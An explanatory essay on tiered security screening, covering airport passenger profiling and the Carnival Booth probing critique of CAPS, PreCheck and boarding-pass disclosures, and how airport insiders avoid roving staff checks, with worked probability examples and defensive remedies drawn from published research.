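# Tiered security screening that insiders can observe and evade

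## What is tiered security screening, and why is it used?

Tiered security screening means sorting people into classes and checking some classes more thoroughly than others. Airports do this to passengers, employers to staff with different clearances, and online services to user accounts. Thorough checks are slow and expensive, so these organizations can rarely apply them to everyone.

Suppose every passenger at an airport walks through a metal detector, and staff can also search 8 of every 100 by hand. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) used this example to criticise CAPS, a computer system that picked US passengers for extra scrutiny. The metal detector is the *base check*, the screening that everyone receives. The *selection rate*, the share of people whom staff pick for a more thorough check, is 8 percent. Now suppose one passenger carries a weapon that the metal detector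 always misses and a hand search always finds. If staff pick passengers at random, his *detection probability* (the chance that all the checks together catch a rule-breaker on one attempt) is also 8 percent, and nothing he does at the checkpoint can change it.

Eight percent is not much, so an obvious step is to stop searching people who are plainly harmless. This is *risk-based screening*, in which the intensity of the check depends on an estimate of how dangerous a person is. Passengers fall into *tiers*, and everyone in a tier gets the same scrutiny. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes one such system, Secure Flight. The programme began by comparing passengers' names with watchlists and now labels each traveller as high, low or unknown risk.

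*Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) distinguishes two ways to build the tiers. Profiling adds checks for people who may pose more risk, while trusted-traveller schemes remove checks for people who pose less. On a fixed budget the two have much the same effect, because checking some people more means checking others less, but they differ in what people know about their own position. A profile is normally secret. Members of a *trusted tier*, who get lighter checks or wider access because someone has vetted them, know they are in it because they applied to join.

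### The efficiency argument

American airports have alternated between tiered and uniform screening. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* (2014), the aviation regulator used crude profiles in the early 1970s to decide whom to screen at all, and screening of every passenger began in 1973. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) mostly treated passengers as equally risky and tried to improve the machines. That approach ran into long queues, a lack of floor space for more lanes and a congressional limit on hiring screeners. According to GAO, there were more than 650 million passengers a year to screen. In 2011 the TSA launched PreCheck, a trusted tier with faster lanes. TSA's *Risk-Based Security* presents the change as a move away from a "one-size-fits-all" approach.

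The case for the change is a strong one, and Jackson and colleagues put numbers on it. They borrow a formula from the theory of search, in which the chance of finding a hidden object is

P = 1 − e^(−r)

where r stands for the resources spent on searching one person. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because each extra minute with the same bag finds less than the minute before.

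Uniform screening that catches 60 percent of attackers, which corresponds to an r of about 0.92, lets four in ten get past. If half of all travellers then join a trusted tier and the resources spent on each of them fall by 75 percent, the freed resources go to an equal number of ordinary travellers, whose r rises to about 1.60. Detection in the ordinary lines rises to 80 percent, so two in ten attackers in those lines get past instead of four, with the same total spending.

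With the reduced resources, the same formula shows detection among trusted travellers dropping to about 20 percent. This does not reduce overall detection as long as every attacker is in an ordinary line, as the example assumes. Jackson and colleagues call such figures best-case numbers, because the full gain requires attackers to keep using a line that has become much riskier for them, when they could choose another route or target, or apply for the trusted tier. By the same arithmetic, the gain disappears once about one in three attackers is in the trusted lane.

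The efficiency argument therefore assumes that nobody changes their behaviour in response to the scheme, though this need not be perfectly true. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) maintains that security can improve overall even when some attackers get into the trusted tier, provided that the savings are spent on screening everyone else. If they aren't, the system is cheaper but no safer. The improvement also depends on many ordinary travellers joining, since each one who does frees resources for the other lines.

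There is a similar argument in policing. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports data in which officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 percent of the time. The officers could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying one. This estimate also depends on people continuing to carry weapons as they did before.

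Screening people by risk has a further limit, even when nobody adapts. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) examines how heavily a screener should rely on risk estimates that are perfectly accurate. Suppose one of N people is the offender, and person i is the offender with probability p_i. The screener picks people one at a time, choosing person i with probability q_i each time, and keeps no record of who has already been cleared. Reaching person i takes 1/q_i picks on average, so the expected number of picks needed to find the offender is the sum of p_i/q_i over all N people.

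The sum comes to N whether the screener picks uniformly, so that every q_i is 1/N, or in strict proportion to risk, so that every q_i equals p_i and each term is 1. Screening in strict proportion to risk is therefore no better than ignoring risk, because the screener keeps returning to the same innocent people with high scores, and the time lost on them cancels the time saved elsewhere. The best rule lies in between, with q_i proportional to the square root of p_i. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives the example of someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist, who should face three times as many screenings.

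Press's result does not rule out tiered screening, because much of the waste comes from not keeping track of who has already passed, and a trusted tier is roughly a way to do that. The result does undercut the intuition that if some targeting is good, more must be better. It also assumes probabilities that nobody has, whereas tiers can be used when risk can only be measured crudely. The Congressional Research Service notes that analysts have only a limited ability to assign specific probabilities to individual threats, so in practice they use broad categories.

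### Four ways to allocate the checks

Estimated risk is only one basis for deciding who gets the thorough check. The main alternatives differ in cost, in how much they reveal to the person being screened, and in how long that knowledge stays useful.

*Universal screening* gives the same full check to everyone who enters. You therefore can't learn from it how the screeners regard you, but you see the whole check every time and can learn what it looks for. The Congressional Research Service cites Raphael Ron, an Israeli aviation security specialist, who complains that attackers can count on detection equipment to do only what it was designed to do. He points out that the box cutters used in the September 2001 hijackings were not prohibited items at the time. Any gap in universal screening is open to everyone.

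When a checkpoint selects individuals at random, you find out whether you were selected today. If the selection is truly random, that doesn't help you predict whether you will be selected tomorrow. After enough visits you could estimate the selection rate, but knowing that it is 8 percent, for example, would not help you avoid being selected.

A *roving check* changes its place and time, so it screens only the people who happen to pass it. Anyone who sees it can tell others where it is, but that information is useful only until the check moves to another door.

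Tiering by estimated risk tends to reveal the longest-lasting information. Staff can keep the formula secret, but they can hardly hide a separate queue or a bag unpacked on a table. People also tend to stay in the same tier. In 2014, a successful PreCheck applicant received a traveller number valid for five years, and the boarding pass showed the holder's status. With the lottery, yesterday's result doesn't help anyone predict today's.

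Real schemes mix these methods. PreCheck members may still face a random thorough search, and the TSA warns that no passenger is guaranteed expedited screening. The Congressional Research Service lists unpredictability among the attributes of risk-based security it collects from the literature. This includes assigning some people at random, so that adversaries have less opportunity to test the system for weaknesses.

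### What insiders can observe

People who work behind an airport checkpoint see it every day, while passengers see it a few times a year. An *insider* is a person with authorised access, who therefore knows something of how the checks work. The *Insider Threat Toolkit* (2022) from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, includes contractors, temporary workers and the self-employed in its definition, as long as their role gives them privileged access to, or knowledge of, secured places, items or information. GAO's *The Quest to Combat Insider Threats at Our Nation's Airports* (2020) counts about 1.8 million airport workers in the United States and notes that many of them would know details of the security procedures.

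The simplest way for an insider to estimate the selection rate is to count their own searches. Someone who enters a building 250 times a year under an 8 percent selection rate should expect about 20 thorough searches, which is enough to give them a fair idea of the rate. An outsider who enters twice learns almost nothing about it.

Insiders also learn how often their colleagues are searched. Ten people who compare notes have 2,500 entries a year between them, enough to notice that people in one job or on one shift are searched more than others. They can learn all this without any bad intentions, because people find being searched annoying and talk about it.

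Staff who work near a roving check can also see when it arrives and leaves, whereas an outsider meets it by surprise or not at all. Some insiders know the screening rules because they wrote them, carry them out or maintain the equipment. The Arab Civil Aviation Organization, ACAO (2019), attributes lax staff screening partly to friendly relations between screeners and the people they screen, and to knowledge of what the equipment cannot do or when it is out of order. Changing how people are selected for screening does not solve the problem if staff know that a scanner is broken.

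ICAO's main answer is randomness. It recommends that staff screening include some random and unpredictable methods "to offset insider knowledge", and that patrols vary too, so that nobody can use reconnaissance or inside information to avoid them. This is sensible but deals with only part of the problem. Randomness stops people from using past checks to predict the next one, but it doesn't stop them from avoiding a check they can already see.

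### The same scheme in software

Computer systems face the same allocation problem as airports, but they assign permissions instead of lanes. Under *risk-based access control*, software calculates a risk score for a request and uses it to decide whether the user gets full access, restricted access or none. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a close variant, *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control*, as granting privileges based on a combination of the user's identity, the mission's need and the level of security risk between the user and the system. Evidence of that risk can include the strength of the login method, the security of the connection and the user's physical location.

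An employee who opens a sensitive file on an office computer might get access immediately. On a personal laptop in another country, the same employee might have to supply a second proof of identity, be allowed to read the file but not copy it, or be refused access. The ordinary login is the base check, and the second proof is the more thorough one. An account that has earned wide permissions and faces few further checks is in a trusted tier, like a traveller in the fast lane.

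Staff clearances are another example. An employer vets a person heavily once, then allows broad access with light daily checks until the next review. In all these settings, somebody estimates the risk posed by a person, account or request and assigns it to a tier, which determines how much scrutiny or access it gets. At an airport, the tier mostly changes the search, and everyone who passes boards the same aircraft. In software, and for cleared staff, the tier often changes access as well, so a mistake about who belongs in the top tier can do more harm.

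Tiered screening systems also share weaknesses. People can learn their tier, for instance by making a *probe*, a harmless pass through the system to see how it treats them. They can avoid a visible check if they notice it before the *turn-back point*, the last moment at which they can still turn round. They can also misuse trusted status, either by passing the vetting with bad intentions, by developing those intentions afterwards, or by tricking or coercing an honest member and using that member's status.

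## How can a group find out who will be searched?

A group can send its members through a checkpoint carrying nothing forbidden and note which of them the staff search. Chakrabarti and Strauss analyzed how such probes would affect CAPS, the American computer system for selecting passengers for extra screening, in a paper they wrote for a university course in May 2002. The journal First Monday published it that October. They called the method "Carnival Booth" because, as at a fairground stall, anyone could step up and see whether they had won.

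### How CAPS picked passengers

In 1997, a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore proposed using existing databases to separate the large majority of low-risk passengers from a small minority who merited more attention. The Federal Aviation Administration and Northwest Airlines finished the first version of the system in 1998. The government kept the details secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss pieced them together from news reports, interviews with airport staff, congressional records and software companies' prototypes.

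In their reconstruction, the software looked up a passenger's ticket purchases at check-in, compared them with a secret profile of past terrorists and calculated a threat score. It then flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, somewhere between 3 and 8 percent. It also flagged a few people at random, because the commission did not want to single out any one group. The Justice Department certified the profile only periodically, so it probably stayed the same for long periods.

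Until September 2001, a flag affected only a passenger's checked luggage, which staff scanned for explosives out of her sight. After the attacks, staff might also question a flagged passenger, search her body and carry-on bags, send her to a separate line or escort her to the gate, so she would almost certainly notice. Chakrabarti and Strauss quote Charles Simonyi, a Microsoft executive, who wrote in Slate that he realised "it was only me they wanted" after staff unpacked all his bags on trip after trip. His article dates from 1997, before CAPS was finished, so presumably an earlier scheme had picked him.

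Keeping the profile secret gives little protection because passengers can see whether they have been flagged. A group only needs to find a member whom CAPS repeatedly does not flag and give that person the dangerous job. It can do this without knowing why CAPS flags some members and not others.

A profile can therefore work well against individuals and still fail against groups. If it flags 90 percent of attackers, each independently of the others, a group of four still has a 34 percent chance of including someone unflagged, and a group of ten has a 65 percent chance. *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) reports that CAPS flagged six of the nineteen hijackers of September 2001, or 32 percent. At that rate, a group of four would almost always include someone unflagged.

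### What a successful probe is worth

To put a number on the damage, Chakrabarti and Strauss write the detection probability as a sum over the ways of catching an attacker:

D = 0.75 × (R + C) + 0.25 × (1 − R − C)

R is the chance that the attacker gets a thorough search through the random draw, and C is the chance that he gets one because the profile flagged him. The thorough search catches him 75 percent of the time. If he avoids it he faces only the base check, which catches him 25 percent of the time. Chakrabarti and Strauss say that they set both figures arbitrarily. The formula simplifies to

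D = 0.25 + 0.5 × (R + C)

so each extra percentage point in the chance of a thorough search adds half a point to the chance of catching him.

Suppose the airport can search 8 percent of passengers. If it picks them all at random, R is 8 percent, C is zero and D is 29 percent. Under CAPS, the airport picks 2 percent at random and uses the profile to pick the other 6 percent, so D is 26 percent plus half of C. If the profile flags half of all attackers, D is 51 percent. CAPS is then far better than random selection, provided that attackers don't probe.

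The result changes when the group can choose whom to send. After an unlimited number of clean probes, the group can be sure that the profile does not flag its chosen member, so C is zero and D falls to 26 percent. CAPS and random selection perform equally well when C is 6 percent. Chakrabarti and Strauss write that CAPS ends up four percentage points worse than random selection, but their figures give a gap of three.

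The three-point drop is small because the base check supplies 24.5 of the remaining 26 points in this example. Against a weapon that only the thorough search can find, and always does, the same probing would cut detection from 8 percent to 2 percent. So the harm from probing depends on how much the thorough search adds to the check that everyone gets.

Chakrabarti and Strauss also tried improving the base check. With random selection, raising its success rate from 25 to 40 percent increases overall detection from 29 to 42.8 percent. With the better base check, even a fully probed CAPS would catch 40.7 percent of attackers, so the method of selection matters much less than the quality of the base check. But Chakrabarti and Strauss don't estimate what the improvement would cost. Better equipment for every passenger might cost far more than a new way of choosing 8 percent of them, so the comparison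 doesn't show how an airport should spend its money.

### How quickly a group learns

Nobody can make unlimited probes, so it matters how much a few reveal. Suppose a member is equally likely to be a type the system flags on 60 percent of trips or a type it flags on 2 percent. Before any probe, the chance of a flag on the next trip is the average of the two, 31 percent.

Now the member makes one trip and nobody flags him. This happens to 40 percent of the heavily flagged type and 98 percent of the other, so the chance that he is the heavily flagged type drops from 50 percent to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.98), or 29 percent. The chance of a flag on his next trip is then 0.29 × 60 percent plus 0.71 × 2 percent, or about 19 percent. Each further trip without a flag lowers both chances again.

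| Clean trips so far | Chance that he is the heavily flagged type | Chance of a flag on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
| 1 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% |

Most of the fall comes from the first two trips, and the third takes his chance of being searched just below the 6 percent break-even. That chance never drops below 2 percent, however often he travels. The group wastes some trips on members who get flagged, but in this example almost half of its members would pass four times in a row.

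Chakrabarti and Strauss studied the same question with a computer simulation. The real distribution of threat scores was secret, so they tried several bell curves. In one, terrorists averaged 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30. In another, the averages were 70 and 20, representing a profile that separated the two groups much better. The simulated group sent a member on flights with 75 randomly generated passengers, replaced him if CAPS flagged him, and attacked once a member had flown the required number of times without being flagged. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of distribution and required number of trips.

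Once the group required four clean trips, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection did. At six trips, the threat score was useless. The choice of distribution made little difference, probably because the simulated group could always recruit another member. A sharper profile makes the group try more people, but whoever finally passes has a low score under either profile.

Chakrabarti and Strauss also drew a legal conclusion from this result. US courts allow airport searches without a warrant if everybody undergoes them, or if there are grounds to suspect the person being searched. CAPS doesn't meet the first condition. They argue that it doesn't meet the second either, because a flag stops being a sign of danger once attackers have learned to avoid it. They concede that a judge might not be persuaded.

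### Do real groups fit the model?

The model assumes that a person who is flagged once will be flagged on every trip. If the system gave everyone a new 31 percent chance of a flag on each trip, every row of the table would show 31 percent and a group would learn nothing by probing. CAPS was in between. The profile was stable, but scores depended on how people bought their tickets, and a flag also depended on who else was on the flight, so someone near the cut-off could get different results on different days.

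The model also leaves out the expense, effort and risk of probing. Chakrabarti and Strauss reasonably assume that police won't arrest a passenger who carries no weapon, whatever his score, but each probe still requires a ticket and several hours, and leaves a name in an airline's records. Leaving these out makes more sense for insiders, who pass the checkpoint on the way to work anyway.

As evidence that terrorists use the method, Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Newsweek's reports that the September 2001 hijackers rehearsed on the flights they later attacked. But Martonosi and Barnett suggest the hijackers had learned from these trial runs that a thorough search posed no threat to their plan. Staff weren't looking for box cutters, so the hijackers had little reason to care who got flagged, and some of those who took part were flagged. The episode shows that groups rehearse, but it is weak evidence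 that they choose members according to who gets flagged.

The fourth assumption is that groups have varied members. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite the range of people who had recently turned to political violence, including a Californian teenager who fought for the Taliban, a British man with a bomb in his shoe and an art student who left pipe bombs in mailboxes. But these people did not all belong to one group, so they only show that terrorists in general vary. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that a group has an endless supply of recruits, or that the system would rate each recruit independently. If intelligence services can connect the members, a flag on one should make a flag on the others more likely.

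Their most interesting objection is that a probe can show an attacker that his chances are poor. They imagine a lone attacker who goes ahead only if he has at least a 25 percent chance of success. There is no random selection, and the profile has a 60 percent chance of flagging him for the thorough search, which would catch him 85 percent of the time. If he isn't flagged, he gets only the base check, which would catch him 20 percent of the time. Without probing, his chance of success is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 41 percent, so he attacks.

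If he probes, he has a 60 percent chance of discovering that he is flagged. He then knows that an attack would succeed only 15 percent of the time, so he gives up. Otherwise he attacks and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Overall, a successful attack now happens with probability 0.4 × 0.80, or 32 percent, so the public is safer than if he had not probed.

Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, but this one fails when a second member is added. If the profile rates the two independently, the chance that at least one is unflagged is 64 percent, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 51 percent. If the profile always rates them alike, the chance of a successful attack stays at 32 percent. Much of the disagreement between the two papers therefore depends on whether a profile that flags one member tends to flag the rest, and neither paper has data on this.

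Martonosi and Barnett guess that the base check catches 20 percent of attackers, that a thorough search catches 50 percent, and that the profile flags half of all attackers. Under these guesses, overall detection is 35 percent. Improving the part of screening that everyone goes through could raise the detection rates of both checks by five points, which would bring overall detection to 40 percent. To get the same result by improving only the profile, the screeners would need it to flag about 67 percent of attackers.

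Deterrence increases the benefit of the five extra points of detection. Martonosi and Barnett assume that groups differ in the chance of success they require before they will attack, and that these minimums are spread evenly between 25 and 75 percent. The extra detection then reduces the probability of a successful attack from 52 to 42 percent, because some groups no longer try. Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge that their inputs are guesses and that a group deterred from attacking aircraft might attack something else.

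### CAPPS II

While researchers argued about the first system, the government was planning a second, CAPPS II, which would use personal and demographic data as well as ticket purchases. In *Airline Security's False Hope?*, Barnett (2003) warned that trial runs would work just as well against CAPPS II.

Barnett thought the system could improve security if it flagged the same share of passengers as before and if nobody relaxed the checks on the rest. The TSA seemed to be planning neither. It said that travellers might notice fewer people being selected, and it described unflagged passengers as people who "clearly pose no threat of terrorism". Barnett saw no reason why a system that selected 2 percent of passengers instead of 5 percent would catch a larger share of terrorists. If the TSA also weakened the checks for unflagged passengers, any attacker the system missed would be more likely to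 get through than before.

An agency that trusts its profile has a reason to spend less on checking everyone else, and a group that has probed the system sends its attacker through that weakened check. This is a more serious danger than the three-point gap in the Carnival Booth model, which holds the base check constant. Barnett (2004), in *CAPPS II*, recommended treating the system as one component of airport security and questioned the claim that it was the foundation. Caulkins (2004), in a published comment also titled *CAPPS II*, called the system a "risky choice" of untested technology.

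CAPPS II never went into service. Soghoian (2008), in *Insecure Flight*, recounts that Delta Air Lines refused to supply passenger data for a test after a public outcry, and that the TSA then abandoned the plan and turned to Secure Flight. The TSA suspended Secure Flight in 2006 over concerns about the protection of personal information, after working on it for four years and spending $140 million.

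### Making probes less informative

If passengers can see who is flagged, one remedy is to hide the flags. Chakrabarti and Strauss note that this is easy with checked luggage, because staff can send a flagged passenger's suitcase through a slower and better scanner without the passenger knowing. It is harder at the checkpoint, where they suggest a single machine that combines a metal detector with a body scanner. Everyone would walk through it, and an officer would discreetly switch on the body scanner for flagged passengers. This works only if the queue, the delay and the officer's behaviour don't reveal who is flagged, and the officer would still know.

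Another answer is to add fresh randomness on every trip. A group can still find an unflagged member, but that member is guaranteed to face some chance of a search, which is R in the Carnival Booth formula. Moving searches from the profile to the random draw raises R but reduces detection of attackers who don't probe. A later section covers how to find the best mix.

Screeners can also rely on evidence that a harmless trip doesn't produce. A person who wants to know whether an X-ray machine can detect a certain weapon has to bring the weapon, and risks arrest if the machine detects it. This is why Chakrabarti and Strauss consider the base check hard to probe. Nervous behaviour may also be hard to test on a harmless trip, since people with nothing to hide have less reason to be nervous. Chakrabarti and Strauss give the example of Ahmed Ressam, who in 1999 drove off a ferry in Washington State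 with explosives in his car, on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport. His false papers had passed an earlier check, but a customs officer, Diana Dean, noticed his odd manner during routine questions and ordered a search. Ressam could not have learned from a rehearsal without explosives how he would behave while carrying them, though one arrest is little evidence of how often officers get this right.

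Punishing people for probing is harder. At an airport, a probe looks like any other passenger taking a flight. A screener could look for unusual patterns of travel or links between passengers, but could not treat an uneventful trip as an offence. The effort and risk of probing therefore depend mostly on how the system is built, and both fell over the following decade. Soghoian pointed out that passengers who were on the no-fly list, or had been picked for extra screening by the airline's computers, could not print a usable boarding pass at home. They could thus learn that something was wrong by trying to check in online, without visiting the airport or risking arrest.

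### The boarding-pass disclosure

In October 2012 the aviation blogger John Butler reported that the barcode on his boarding pass contained his PreCheck status, which the airline had not encrypted. Because passengers could print their passes at home, anyone with a barcode reader could find out in advance whether they would get the lighter checks on that flight (*Concerns raised about airline boarding pass barcodes*, 2012).

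Unlike the repeated probes in the Carnival Booth model, which reveal how the system usually treats a person, the barcode appeared to reveal how it would treat him that day. Random searches of PreCheck members are of little use if a traveller can find out at home that he has been selected and cancel the trip, well before the turn-back point.

The formula shows how much a scheme could lose in this way. If an airport picks 8 percent of passengers at random but reveals the choice a day early, an attacker can wait for a day when it hasn't picked him. R drops to zero along with C, and detection falls from 29 percent to the 25 percent that the base check provides. Chakrabarti and Strauss had treated random selection as proof against any tactic, which is true provided that nobody learns the result too soon.

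A reader commenting on Schneier's *Hacking TSA PreCheck* (2012) questioned what Butler had found, objecting that the code might show only that a passenger was eligible, with the random draw still to come when staff scanned the pass. Outsiders could not tell, because the TSA was not commenting. Schneier, a security specialist, was not very worried, because he thought PreCheck screening was enough for everyone. But he called the design dumb and asked why the person checking boarding passes didn't just send a random 10 percent of PreCheck passengers to the regular line.

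*Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* (2012), a response to press coverage of the affair, proposed the same thing with a pair of dice, and encryption for any risk information that had to stay on the pass. A practical objection is that busy staff might stop selecting people when the line backs up. Another of Schneier's readers guessed that the planners had put the result in the barcode for this reason. A draw made in advance leaves a record that supervisors can check. A machine at the checkpoint could make the draw on the spot and record it, but someone would have to pay for the machine.

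### US prescreening in 2025 and 2026

Airlines now print PreCheck status openly on boarding passes, a disclosure that looked like a leak in 2012. TSA admits nobody to the PreCheck lane without that mark. Passengers selected for enhanced screening may find the letters SSSS on their passes. According to the travel site The Points Guy, Secure Flight selects them by a mix of risk analysis and chance.

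Secure Flight now does most of the sorting. Its watchlists are a no-fly list of people who may not board and a selectee list of people who get a more thorough search. It also receives lists of low-risk people from federal and other organisations. According to PolicyRisk's *TSA Tweaks Passenger Info Grab for Secure Flights*, a summary of a 2025 government notice, Secure Flight uses those lists to identify travellers for PreCheck and tells the airline what to print on each boarding pass.

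The TSA decides PreCheck eligibility separately for each flight. BoardingArea describes a member who lost the faster lane on one trip and learned that she had been "randomly selected" for regular screening. But if the boarding pass shows the result, the passenger can know it before reaching the checkpoint. To surprise passengers on the day, the TSA relies on other measures around the airport, which it calls "unpredictable" and "both seen and unseen".

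The trusted tier is still growing in importance. In August 2026 TSA named improvements to PreCheck among the first initiatives of its new strategy (TSA, 2026). In September it began letting members at 13 airports apply for passes to go through security without a flight, to meet friends or see off relatives. Trusted status now brought access that other people don't have, as well as a shorter search. CNN's *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago* reports that the agency extended the programme to hundreds more airports in October and withdrew the extension within days, without explaining why.

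On 5 June 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies, one of the less visible tiers of screening. Under this programme, the TSA flagged certain travellers for extra scrutiny and federal air marshals watched them on their journeys. Noem said that it cost $200 million a year, had never stopped a terrorist and had become a political weapon (The Washington Times, 2025). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the claim that it had become a political weapon a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*, 2025). Republicans in Congress continued to investigate. At a Senate hearing that September, Paul (2025) said that the programme had put members of Congress and decorated soldiers under surveillance, and he warned against bringing it back under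 another name.

Quiet Skies never caught a terrorist, but this is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. Attacks on aircraft are so rare that a good programme might have caught nobody either, and any attackers it frightened off would not appear in its records. For much the same reason, its defenders can't easily show that it worked. Hiding a flag from attackers also hides it from innocent travellers who might complain and from outsiders who might notice a pattern in the mistakes. The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*, citing CBS News, reports that a senator's husband came off the watchlist after she spoke to the head of the TSA, an option few travellers have.

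## How do employees avoid random and roving checks?

To avoid a roving check, an airport worker needs to find out where it is and then use another door or come back later. Federal inspectors have watched workers at US airports turn away from these checks. Roving checks on staff became compulsory there days after a smuggling case in Orlando.

On 5 March 2007, two employees of the airline Comair, Zabdiel Santiago Balaguer and Thomas Munoz, arrived at Orlando International Airport in uniform. Balaguer entered the secure area where staff sort luggage at 3:39 a.m. Five minutes later a security camera recorded Munoz inside with a large black duffel bag, and at 3:48 he left without it. Balaguer returned later that morning as a passenger and went through the checkpoint carrying nothing prohibited. Munoz retrieved the bag, hid with it in a bathroom for several hours and boarded Balaguer's flight to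 San Juan, Puerto Rico. The bag held 13 handguns, an assault rifle and 8 pounds of marijuana.

The staff entrance had no check. *TSA's Security Screening Procedures for Employees at Orlando International Airport* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2008) reports that no rule at the time required airports to screen their employees, and that eight staff entrances on one level of the terminal had no screening. Police received an anonymous tip about the men just before departure. Officers took Balaguer off the plane and found only a cigarette lighter, and the plane left with Munoz and the guns on board. Airport staff identified Munoz from door records and camera footage while he was in the air. When TSA officers in San Juan stopped everyone leaving the plane, he said "I'm busted" and handed over the bag.

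Munoz told investigators that he was short of money and that Balaguer had offered him $4,000 to $5,000. The background checks on airport workers did not cover their finances. A later section covers people who become threats after passing vetting.

On 9 March, four days after the flight, the TSA made a roving check called the Aviation Direct Access Screening Program (ADASP) mandatory nationwide. Teams of officers set up temporary stations at staff doors, vehicle gates and boarding gates, where they checked badges, searched people and their bags, and tested belongings for traces of explosives. The teams moved around and varied how long they stayed so that workers could not predict where they would be.

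### What inspectors saw at the doors

The inspector general's staff visited seven airports between November 2007 and April 2008. Most of the airport managers, airlines, police and vendors they interviewed thought ADASP deterred workers from bringing in prohibited items. But at several airports the inspectors saw employees approach a door, notice the screening station and turn away. People also told them that employees used their phones to warn colleagues where the teams were. The inspectors said some workers might also wait for a team to leave or use another entrance, but did not report seeing this.

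A worker who turns away from a check may just be late for a shift and avoiding the queue, and the inspectors could not know what was in the bags of people who left. A smuggler can turn away just as easily, and does not stand out if honest colleagues do it too.

Honest workers also make the warnings more useful to smugglers. Someone who tells a group of friends about a long queue at the north door can unknowingly warn one who is carrying a gun. Few workers need to send such warnings. If each worker who passes a station has a 10 percent chance of sending one, the chance that at least one worker has done so is 65 percent after ten workers and 88 percent after twenty.

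Most of the ADASP teams that the inspectors watched had set up in front of the staff door, where approaching workers could see them. At one airport the team stood behind the door, so workers did not learn about the check until they had opened the door, and by then it was too late to choose another.

### The turn-back point in numbers

The team behind the door had moved the warning past the turn-back point. To see how much this matters, take an airport with ten equally busy staff doors and two screening teams that pick their doors at random. A worker who knows nothing about where the teams are has a 20 percent chance of meeting one. Now suppose that 90 percent of the workers with something to hide find out in time, and that all of them then use a door without a team. Only the other 10 percent still face the 20 percent chance, so the overall chance that a worker with something to hide meets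 a check is

0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent

The teams' records would not show that workers were being warned. If 1,000 workers come in each day and 10 of them are smuggling, the teams would screen about 200 people a day whether or not warnings circulated. On average, they would screen two smugglers a day without warnings but only one every five days with them. A supervisor who saw so few finds might conclude that the staff were honest or that the programme was deterring smuggling.

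Four teams would cost twice as much and raise the chance only from 2 to 4 percent. Reducing the warnings is more effective, and how to do that depends on where they come from.

Suppose that 80 percent of smugglers would notice a station outside the door in time, and that half would get a warning message from a colleague. If the two warnings are independent, 10 percent of smugglers get neither (0.2 × 0.5), which matches the example above. With the station behind the door, smugglers can no longer see it in time, but colleagues can still message them. Half the smugglers then get no warning, and the chance of a check rises to 10 percent.

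Warnings take time to spread, so a short stay also reduces the share of smugglers who get one in time. Suppose two-thirds of smugglers have a colleague who would warn them, and the warning arrives 15 minutes after the team does. If the team stays for an hour, the warning protects those smugglers for three-quarters of the stay, so half of all smugglers get a useful warning, as assumed above. If the team leaves after 20 minutes, the warning protects them for only a quarter of the stay, and about 17 percent of all smugglers get a useful warning.

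| Arrangement | Smugglers warned in time | Chance that a smuggler meets a check |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams in front of doors, one hour each | 90% | 2% |
| Four teams in front of doors, one hour each | 90% | 4% |
| Two teams in front of doors, 20 minutes each | 83% | 3% |
| Two teams behind doors, one hour each | 50% | 10% |
| Two teams behind doors, 20 minutes each | 17% | 17% |

Short stays help little when everyone can see the team, because seeing the station is enough to warn employees, but they help much more when the team is behind the door. The table ignores the time a team spends moving, however. If each move takes ten minutes, a team that stays for 20 minutes loses a third of its shift, and the 17 percent in the last row falls to 11. With one-hour stays behind the door, the 10 percent falls to about 9. Most of the practical gain therefore comes from placing the team behind the door.

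All these inputs are invented, and real doors are more complicated. Workers already inside may see the team and warn those on their way in. Some doors open onto a corridor with no room for a table and a queue. A worwho opens the door and sees the team can also turn back, unless the rules require everyone who opens it to be screened.

The inspectors also advised the TSA to ask airports for badge logs, which many staff entrances keep, and look for workers who used other entrances when a team was present. If a door normally admits 100 people an hour but admits only 60 when a team is outside, roughly 40 have gone elsewhere or decided to wait. The TSA could then estimate how many workers avoid the checks, which it cannot do from the number of people screened.

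The logs can also help identify individuals who may be avoiding checks. Suppose a worker uses the same door nine days out of ten. If a team has been at that door on ten of his working days, and he went in elsewhere on eight of them, the probability of this happening by accident is less than one in a million. He may still have been avoiding the queues rather than the search. The pattern would justify a closer look, such as a search at whichever door he uses next, but not an accusation. The logs would also not reveal a worker who sent a colleague in with the bag.

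### More screenings at the same doors

According to *America's Airports* (2017), a report by House Homeland Security Committee staff, the TSA ended ADASP in December 2009. Its later worker checks, called Playbook operations, had much the same weakness. Committee staff watched them at two airports and found that the teams generally worked at busy employee entrances, which a worker who wanted to avoid screening could easily avoid. The TSA replied that behaviour-detection officers and police watched for people who tried to evade the teams. Committee staff still thought that the pattern could easily become predictable.

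A manager who counts screenings has a reason to send teams to the busiest doors. Suppose two of the ten doors handle half of all entries and the teams always stand there. They would screen half of the people coming in, which would look good in a monthly report, but a smuggler who had noticed the pattern could avoid the teams by using any of the other eight doors.

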